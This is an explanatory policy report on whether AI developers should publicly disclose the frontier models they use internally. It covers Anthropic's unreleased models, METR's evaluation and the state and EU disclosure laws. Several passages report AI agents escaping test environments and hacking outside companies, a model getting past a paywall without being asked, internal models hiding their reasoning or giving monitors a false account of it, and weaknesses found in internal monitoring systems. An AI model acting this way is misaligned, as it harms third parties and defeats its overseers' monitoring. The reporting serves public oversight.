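# Should the existence of internally deployed frontier AI systems be publicly disclosed?

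## What is an internally deployed AI model, and what would disclosing its existence mean?

An internally deployed AI model is one that its developer uses inside the company, for example to write software, run experiments or produce training data for the next model. Staff at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind get access to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) before the public does, often weeks or months earlier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. Some models are never released. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff were making heavy use of a model it called only "Model 2", and that it had no plans to release it. Outsiders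 know about Model 2 because Anthropic mentioned it, and the policy question is whether companies should be required to disclose that such models exist.

### One model, from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, illustrates the stages well because the company published some of the dates. The first stage is training, which starts with pretraining, when the model learns from an enormous amount of material, in this case web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models. In post-training, the developer shapes the result into an assistant that behaves as intended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model's announcement, explains that the company takes "snapshots" at various points during training and keeps different versions, including a "helpful only" one without any safeguards. So even at this stage, "the model"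 could refer to several things.

A model snapshot becomes internally deployed when somebody in the company uses it for real work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish development, when people are still building the tool, from deployment, when the system is performing tasks and generating value for the organisation. Running a benchmark on a snapshot is development, while asking the same snapshot to fix a bug in the company's own code is deployment.

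Early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review (a check on whether the model behaves as its makers intend) before opening an early version to widespread internal use. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. Staff got that version on 24 February 2026. Such reviews seem to have become routine by August, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included a section on a "pre-internal-deployment review process". Because the February review came before widespread use, but not necessarily before all use, a few people may have used the model earlier. A legal duty that starts with the first use by any employee might therefore have started before 24 February.

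Testing continued while staff were using the model, and outside groups, including government organisations, also tested it. On 26 March, thirty days after wide staff use began, Fortune (2026) reported that a data leak had revealed the model's existence. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, six weeks after wide staff use began, and gave access to a small number of partners that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. Mythos Preview skipped the further stage of general release. Anthropic later split a successor into Fable 5, which has extra safeguards and is for general use, and Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards and is only for a few trusted partners.

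A model can stop at any point on this path. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. A model that stays inside the company can also keep changing. Kwon and Casper point out that customers want stable versions and fixed release dates, and that without customers a company can keep retraining a system and connecting it to other systems, with no obvious moment at which one model ends and another begins.

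### Two definitions

Stix and colleagues count an AI system as internally deployed when only the organisation that developed it can access or use it. Kwon and Casper define the term in nearly the same way. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject that restriction. They define an internally deployed model as any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, meaning tasks that materially shape the company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. They list AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. They include models that the company also sells, because their questions about a model's autonomy and the controls on it are the same either way. They use "unreleased" for models that only the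 developer can use.

Anthropic's models from 2026 show how much the definitions differ. The company made heavy internal use of both Model 2 and Mythos 5 for coding, agentic work and data generation. It acknowledged in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that it used that model the same way, though it was on general sale. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes another model, "Model 1", as broadly similar to Mythos 5 and not expected to be widely used inside or outside the company.

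| Model | Who could use it | Internal deployment for Stix and colleagues? | For Charnock and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | Anthropic staff | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos 5 | Staff and a few trusted partners | No | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 | Staff and the public | No | Yes |
| Model 1 | Staff, without wide use | Yes, once staff have it to use | Only if it does privileged tasks |

Under the exclusive definition, Mythos 5 stops counting as internally deployed as soon as the first partner logs in, even if Anthropic's own use of it hasn't changed. It is also hard to tell when a model stops being exclusively internal. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, notes that a small set of outside customers had Mythos Preview through a research programme before the announcement. If those customers count, the model stopped being an internal deployment before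 Anthropic announced it. If a law covered only models used exclusively inside a company, companies could easily avoid it by giving one friendly customer an account.

The wider definition closes that loophole, but it also covers models whose existence is already public, such as Opus 4.6. It may also miss some private models. Kwon and Casper worry about a company that uses a powerful private model to analyse its users' behavioural data and make its products more engaging, which is not obviously a privileged task. Charnock and colleagues reply that a model available only to its developer will very likely do privileged tasks as well, which is probably right for a frontier model.

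For most purposes, it is better to define internal deployment broadly, as the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. Whether the model is unreleased is then a separate question. A duty to disclose existence makes a practical difference for unreleased models that are in use inside the company and that the public doesn't know about.

### Why use inside the company matters

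AI research automation, in which AI models do the work of developing further models, is the internal use with the largest stakes. Stix and colleagues forecast in 2025 that a company able to automate its own researchers could go from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions, and that whoever was ahead would then pull further ahead. In November 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, published a measurement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it extensive access to non-public data. As Mowshowitz summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI doing AI research was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.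 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The range for the speed-up is wide and the figures cover one company, but they lend weight to Kwon and Casper's point that what a company does with its private models now determines which public models exist later, and how soon.

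An internal model may also have access to sensitive infrastructure. It may read the company's proprietary code, write to its experimental code and launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Kwon and Casper add that companies often use helpful-only versions for research. Charnock and colleagues write that a misaligned or compromised internal model could skew safety research, plant exploitable flaws in code or poison its successors' training data. In 2025 Stix and colleagues acknowledged that there was no public evidence about what access internal models had, and that their own account was partly speculative. Somewhat more evidence is available now. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Mowshowitz points to an Anthropic evaluation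 in which a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, which the company discovered only in a later review. This happened in testing rather than staff use, but it bears on whether a company would notice similar incidents in internal use. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

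The third concern is that if a handful of executives and engineers control a model much stronger than anything available elsewhere, they hold power that nobody outside can check. Stix and colleagues describe an extreme scenario in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that a company accumulates power undetected and democratic institutions break down, gradually or abruptly. Kwon and Casper describe a more ordinary one, in which an employee with the right permissions rewrites an internal system's standing instructions and directs it toward a harmful goal. This concern has the least evidence behind it, since both scenarios are hypothetical. It is also the one for which secrecy about a model's existence matters most, because people who do not know that a model exists cannot ask who controls it.

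### Disclosure of what, to whom and when

Calls for transparency about internal models often combine demands to disclose a model's existence with demands to disclose content, meaning details about the model. An existence disclosure states only that a model exists and is in use, as in "Anthropic's staff use an unreleased model called Model 2." That Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, or that staff use it to generate data, is content. Charnock and colleagues ask almost entirely for content, under the headings of capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They considered asking companies how many internal deployments they have running at any one time, but put it among the lower priorities. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because even a bare announcement that a new model exists reveals to competitors that a training run has succeeded, and Charnock and colleagues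 count early knowledge of a new run as sensitive business information.

Who can read the disclosure is a separate choice. Stix and colleagues would share information with "select stakeholders", such as cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Charnock and colleagues would publish a high-level account and send the sensitive details to regulators and trusted evaluators. Confidential reporting can give officials a lot of information to act on without the public knowing that the model exists.

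The two proposals also differ on timing. Stix and colleagues want a system card before internal deployment starts. Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. Mythos Preview was in wide use for 42 days before its announcement, so the 90-day schedule alone might not have required a report in that time. In that case, a report before the announcement would have depended on whether the developer judged the change in its internal use to be significant.

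A disclosure duty could also apply to each model or to the company as a whole. "We use models stronger than the ones we sell" is a company-level statement, which is easy to make but not very informative. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier developers, requires registration that identifies the companies but not their internal systems, as Kwon and Casper note. Entries for individual models would be more informative, but somebody would have to decide when a snapshot or a retrained version counts as a new model, and a developer with dozens of exploratory versions would have a stake in that decision.

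The central question is only whether a company should have to tell the public that a particular model exists and is in use inside the company (public existence disclosure). Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. Knowing that a model exists is about the least an outsider needs to start asking for the rest of that information.

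In 1973, a US government advisory committee addressed a similar question about privacy. It said that no record-keeping system for personal data must be kept secret. The comparison is useful because this principle also starts with disclosing that a system exists, and half a century of practice shows what such a rule can achieve and how organisations get around it.

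## What does the public now learn about models that labs use but have not released?

The public now learns that some unreleased models exist and occasionally how capable they are, but usually weeks or months late. Most of this information is about one company, Anthropic. Nearly all of the detail comes from the companies or from evaluators they have given access, and the rest comes from leaks and staff who talk to reporters.

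### Six weeks of Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview has the best-documented dates of any model that a company used before announcing it.

| Date in 2026 | Inside Anthropic | What the public could know |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff get an early version for wide use | No announcement |
| 26 March | Staff use continues | Fortune reports the leak |
| 7 April | Selected partners get access | Anthropic announces the model |
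| 5 November | Staff have newer unreleased models | METR publishes a chart that includes the early version |

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, treats a delay of this kind as normal for frontier companies. The model also changed during the delay. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes between an "early" version, taken from an internal checkpoint, and a much stronger "April" version that went to the partners.

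Six weeks is not long, but Mythos Preview was a large step. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos #3* that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method also common in educational testing. It estimates how hard each test is and how able each model is from the same results, which puts both on one scale. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

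*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and that Mythos Preview, two months later, scored about 161. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year, so two months would normally have added fewer than three. The score for Mythos Preview is less certain than earlier ones because most of the benchmarks had become too easy for it. Even so, Anthropic's staff worked for six weeks with a model well above the trend, and outsiders who followed the public releases could not see that the trend had broken.

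### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of November 2026 gives the fullest public picture of one company's unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, the computing power used for training, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

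*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models and worked from records and interviews. METR had been able to do more when it evaluated Mythos 5.1 before that model's release. It ran some tests of its own over ten business days, in addition to studying Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit the published summary of that evaluation, whereas METR kept control of its conclusions in the November assessment.

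The most useful thing METR published is probably a chart that puts internal and public models on one timeline, with each internal model dated by the day when most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz points out that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. Including the most recent ones raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. To see this, outsiders needed the models' scores, which are content disclosure, as well as their names and dates.

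The figure of 1.9 is less certain than METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests. As Brinsa notes, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR added models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR's broader judgment that the pace has doubled, which applies only to well-specified tasks, therefore depends partly on evidence that the public has not seen. Not everyone on the METR team agreed with that judgment.

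Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public therefore received some conclusions without the evidence for them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot see which bottlenecks it considered. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause are also redacted, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right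 now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted text.

Anthropic says the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible, since a description of what speeds up research at one company could help others speed up theirs. But readers cannot tell whether a given redaction hides a technique or something embarrassing to the company, and the group wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

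Anthropic also controlled METR's access. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

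Even in this form, the assessment changed the minds of people who follow AI closely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) had been forecasting when a company would rather rely on automated AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Before METR's report, the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Five days after it, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Mowshowitz was less impressed, because people inside the companies had been saying much the same for months. The forecasters may have overreacted to a single uncertain figure, but they had no outside measurement of this kind until November.

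### How far ahead are the internal models?

*If it's not safe for the public*, a forum post by Brinton on 24 November, used METR's chart to measure the gap between Anthropic's best internal model and its best public one. It compared them for each day from late February, when staff got the early Mythos Preview, to late September, when an internal model labelled "Model 4" appears on the chart. The internal model was ahead by about 5 index points on average. The figure rises to 5.4 after allowing for a period when Fable was off the market (the technology vendor Apolo says the US government had ordered it taken down), and falls to 4.5 in another variant of the calculation.

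Five points on Anthropic's index equal nearly four months of progress at the old rate of 15.5 points a year, or about two months at 1.9 times that rate, which is METR's estimate of the recent pace. So Anthropic's staff were on average two to four months of progress ahead of the public, provided that Anthropic has not rescaled its index since the spring.

If development keeps speeding up, any rule that allows a fixed delay before disclosure will let a company hide more and more progress, even if the deadline looks strict today. Six weeks of progress came to about 1.8 points at the old rate and comes to about 3.4 at the new one.

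Brinton's average could be too high or too low. It starts on the day a much stronger model came into wide use and opened the gap, so including the quieter months before would probably lower the figure. But a small team may have had each model for some time before most employees did, and the chart doesn't count that time. The calculation also covers only Anthropic and uses scores on tests with clear answers, where a lead may not translate into an equal lead in ordinary research work. Brinton uses the average to argue that labs should do their research only with models they have already released, which is a much stronger demand than disclosure.

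### One risk report in two versions

METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which offers a rare chance to see what a published version leaves out. The public version runs to 186 pages, and Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, found almost all of it meaningfully new and some of it alarming. The difference METR found between the two versions concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

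Brinsa reports that in the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

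The number matters because Anthropic has tied a threshold to it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of safety commitments. Cotra explains that, under the policy, AI has "dramatically" accelerated progress if Anthropic observes or expects its capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI automation is a plausible cause. Readers of the public version would have concluded that Anthropic was below this threshold, while those who saw the private version would have concluded that it might already be above it.

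The public sentence matched the company's central estimate, so it wasn't false, and the private version even included a reason to think the true figure was lower. But the public version left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure Anthropic was about it, and a reader deciding whether to worry would have wanted to know both. Anthropic went further in early November, stating in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had read METR's assessment by then, thought the company already had.

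A report can also leave out evidence without visible redactions, which at least show readers where something is missing. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, had no redactions that the company asked METR to comment on, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Yet it relied heavily on internal evaluations, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and only summarized the results. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the survey in particular was weak evidence, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

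### Announcements, incidents and leaks

Companies also reveal unreleased models when they have an achievement to announce. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and credited an unreleased "research" version of Claude. Both announcements revealed that a powerful unreleased model existed, and anyone with the training could check the mathematics. But a proof doesn't show how many employees use the model, which of the company's systems it can reach, or what it does when nobody is monitoring it.

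Companies sometimes disclose incidents that reflect badly on them. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) describes several examples. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It reported further breaches on 16 September. Two days later Google announced that Gemini had hacked three companies' systems in May, so the public learned of it about four months later. Attacks on other companies are harder to keep quiet than most incidents within a developer's own systems, because an outside victim may notice and report them.

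Journalists have reported some of the rest. According to Bot Mutiny, Axios reported and Anthropic confirmed that during an internal statistics project, Claude got past a paywall to collect vote totals from Georgia without being asked. Anthropic added that Claude had not accessed any individual voter records.

On 24 November, Axios published a much broader account, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. They said that some of the most advanced internal models hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false account of it. Mills also attributes the attack on Hugging Face to unreleased models.

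Two dozen sources are a lot for one story, but they are anonymous, and the article gives no model names, dates or test scores. The description "far more powerful" is hard to reconcile with a gap of two to four months, but the METR chart that Brinton used ends in September, and the companies may have made large advances since then. Alarmed employees may also be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. In the replies that Mills quotes, the companies do not dispute the main point. OpenAI's spokesperson referred to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

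*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written papers with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, think that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". As with most of what Axios heard, outsiders have little means of checking this claim.

Mills's sources also described a debate about whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. The public would then learn much less than it does now, because companies publish their most detailed accounts of a model, such as system cards, when they announce it, and may never publish them for a model they don't release.

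### Companies that say little

No other company has published anything like METR's chart of Anthropic's models, so outsiders cannot repeat Brinton's calculation for OpenAI, Google or Meta. The nearest thing is a pilot assessment that METR ran at all four companies between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run inside a company but outside its control. METR assessed each company as a whole rather than each model. It reported that, except where the text noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. That is a much better result than in November, when the subject was the pace of research and the companies' commercial secrets were more central to it.

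The assessment also shows that evaluators can work inside a company while the public does not know about its newest model. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for most of those four weeks, which ended ten days before the leak. METR's report came out in May, after the announcement.

OpenAI has been a little more open. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. The public learns something from the exercise about the controls on internal models, but not how far ahead of released models they are.

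METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have worked with it on pilot risk assessments. The list does not include xAI or any Chinese developer, so the public has no outside assessment from METR for these companies and must rely on what they choose to say. Their absence doesn't mean that they have stronger models in private, and some may have no significant gap between their internal and released models.

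Where companies publish no figures, outsiders estimate. *My picture of the present in AI* reports how long a task the best public models can complete reliably, but for internal models it gives only the author's expectation. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a figure Anthropic had volunteered: its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. The result depends on assumptions about the quality of the code, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looks for signs of acceleration in the companies' revenue, which is even less direct evidence of what their private models can do.

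Anthropic has published the most, and it also has the most alarming public record. Its critics can quote its own risk report and METR's findings against it, but they have much less to quote against a company that has published nothing. As long as disclosure is voluntary, this gives cautious executives at quieter companies a reason not to publish more.

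## What does the law already require labs to reveal about internal use?

No US law requires a company to tell the public that it is using an unreleased model. California requires large developers to report the risks of internal use to a state office, and New York will do the same from January 2027, but both states keep the reports confidential. The EU's AI Act provides for a public list of powerful models, which could include unreleased ones, but it is unsettled whether the Act covers a model that a company never sells.

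The useful questions about each law are whether internal use triggers a duty to disclose, who receives the information and when, and whether the public can read it.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million.

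Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders a model mainly to help develop or evaluate it doesn't count. Use by the company's own staff is therefore never deployment, regardless of how many of them use the model or how important their work is.

The main public document the law requires is a transparency report, which a company must publish by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The deadline for Mythos Preview was probably 7 April 2026, when partners got the model, rather than 24 February, when staff did.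 Anthropic doesn't have to publish a report for Model 2 as long as only its staff use it. When a company does release a model, it doesn't have to disclose in the report how long it had already been using the model internally.

Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, including risks from internal use such as a model getting around the company's oversight. The framework describes procedures and need not name any models. However, a company must comply with the framework it publishes, so if a developer promised in it to announce every internal model within 30 days, breaking that promise would break the law. The developer could still withdraw the promise, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change.

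Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that handles disasters, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The statute does not list what a summary must contain. A company could apparently cover all its internal models in a few paragraphs without naming them, in which case even the office would not know that a particular model existed. The office must review developers' incident reports, but it is not required to review the summaries.

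The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required labs to publicly disclose risk assessments for internally used models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators amended the bill to remove that requirement and make the summaries confidential. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

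From January 2027, the office must also produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the report will contain anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. It does not have to cover the internal-use summaries, so readers may not learn how many companies sent one.

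### When an internal model causes an incident

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and the report form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. A report could therefore alert officials to a model they did not know about. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". But the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

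The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain that position. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by the very high figures above. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that causes another company to lose time and money but injures nobody will usually fall outside all of these categories. Pho writes that the law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

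Employees could also disclose internal use. SB 53 protects some employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Kwon and Casper point out that this covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Amendments removed contractors, according to the Assembly analysis. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists, so it would not have protected the people who spoke to Axios in November. Employees also could not report the use of a secret model as a violation, because the law permits it.

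Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more positive about SB 53's design in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law. They say the law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. They see it as a first step that generates evidence for later policy. They want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

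For internal models, SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Companies write the summaries that the Office of Emergency Services receives, and the law gives the office no express power to inspect the models or demand the data behind a summary. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, but a company that never mentions a model has made no statement about it.

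By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review need not consider the definition of "deploy", which leaves internal use out of the public reports.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of California's wording, including the definition of "deploy", so New York also requires a transparency report only when a lab makes a model available to outsiders.

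New York's rules on confidential summaries differ from California's in two ways. A developer that wants a schedule other than every three months needs the agreement of the new Department of Financial Services office that will run the scheme, whereas in California it can set a reasonable schedule itself. New York's office may also share the summaries with other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that the office share confidential safety reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would let more officials learn about internal models without making the information public.

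New York's bill also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts risk assessments that developers submit under section 1421 from public-records requests, but the duty to submit summaries is in section 1422. California's exemption refers to the correct section, so New York's drafters probably moved the duty and forgot to update the reference. Someone could request the summaries on this basis, but a court would probably refuse to order their release because the act separately requires the office to limit access to authorised staff.

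The act's most distinctive part is its registration requirement, which bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This is one of the few duties in any of the state laws that applies before outsiders get access. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened, with a deadline of 1 January, and that the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law.

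But the registration covers companies, not their models. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the codified section, requires a statement with the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. A company renews its registration every two years, or sooner if its information changes materially. Starting to use a new model internally changes none of this information. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company covered.

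New York may still be the US state that could most easily require developers to disclose that their internal models exist. The same section provides that a disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and section 1429 allows the office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would serve safety and transparency. Its examples are modest, such as information after an incident, but the list is expressly not exhaustive. The office could argue that these powers let it ask developers for the names of the frontier models their staff use, and publish them. Developers would probably answer that only the legislature can make so large a change, particularly as the act treats information on internal use as confidential everywhere else. The wording allows either reading, and to avoid a lawsuit, the office could start by collecting the names without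 publishing them.

From 2028 the office must also send state leaders an annual report, which may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. That makes it broader than California's report on incidents. For example, the office could state how many unreleased models companies are using, as long as it reveals no trade secrets.

### Illinois and the other states

Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law modelled on California's and New York's (KPMG, 2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical, except that Illinois's SB 315 also requires large developers to undergo independent third-party audits. Advocates had sought audits in California and New York too, without success. The audits are annual and start in 2028, according to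 the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

An independent audit could fill part of the gap that confidential summaries leave. If the auditor has to check whether a company follows its own framework, and that framework covers internal use, the auditor needs to know which models staff are using and what those models can access. However, the auditor would be bound by confidentiality, and nothing in the shared definitions suggests that Illinois treats staff use as a release that must be disclosed to the public.

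Other states may follow the same pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that companies must implement and publish. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument for simple rules, but the transparency that states have settled on is mostly about how a company makes decisions, and someone could read every published framework without learning which models exist.

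The state laws may influence what developers do elsewhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, and according to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis of a de facto national standard. If one large state required labs to disclose that their internal systems exist, people across the country might therefore learn about them. But federal policy could undo the state laws. KPMG warns that Executive Order 14365 and the White House's national policy framework for AI may lead to challenges to some of them.

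### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place such models on the EU market. Kwon and Casper argue that these rules probably also cover most models in internal use. The Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system for one's own use. This definition concerns systems, not models, but under Recital 97, an explanatory passage, a model should count as placed on the market when a company builds its own model into a system that it puts into service. Internal use nearly always involves connecting a model to tools, permissions and company data, which makes it part of a system.

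A company could object that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An unreleased model used mainly for AI research seems to fit that description. Kwon and Casper answer a similar objection, based on the Act's exemption for systems built solely for scientific research. They argue that the exemption was not meant to cover work that speeds up commercial development.

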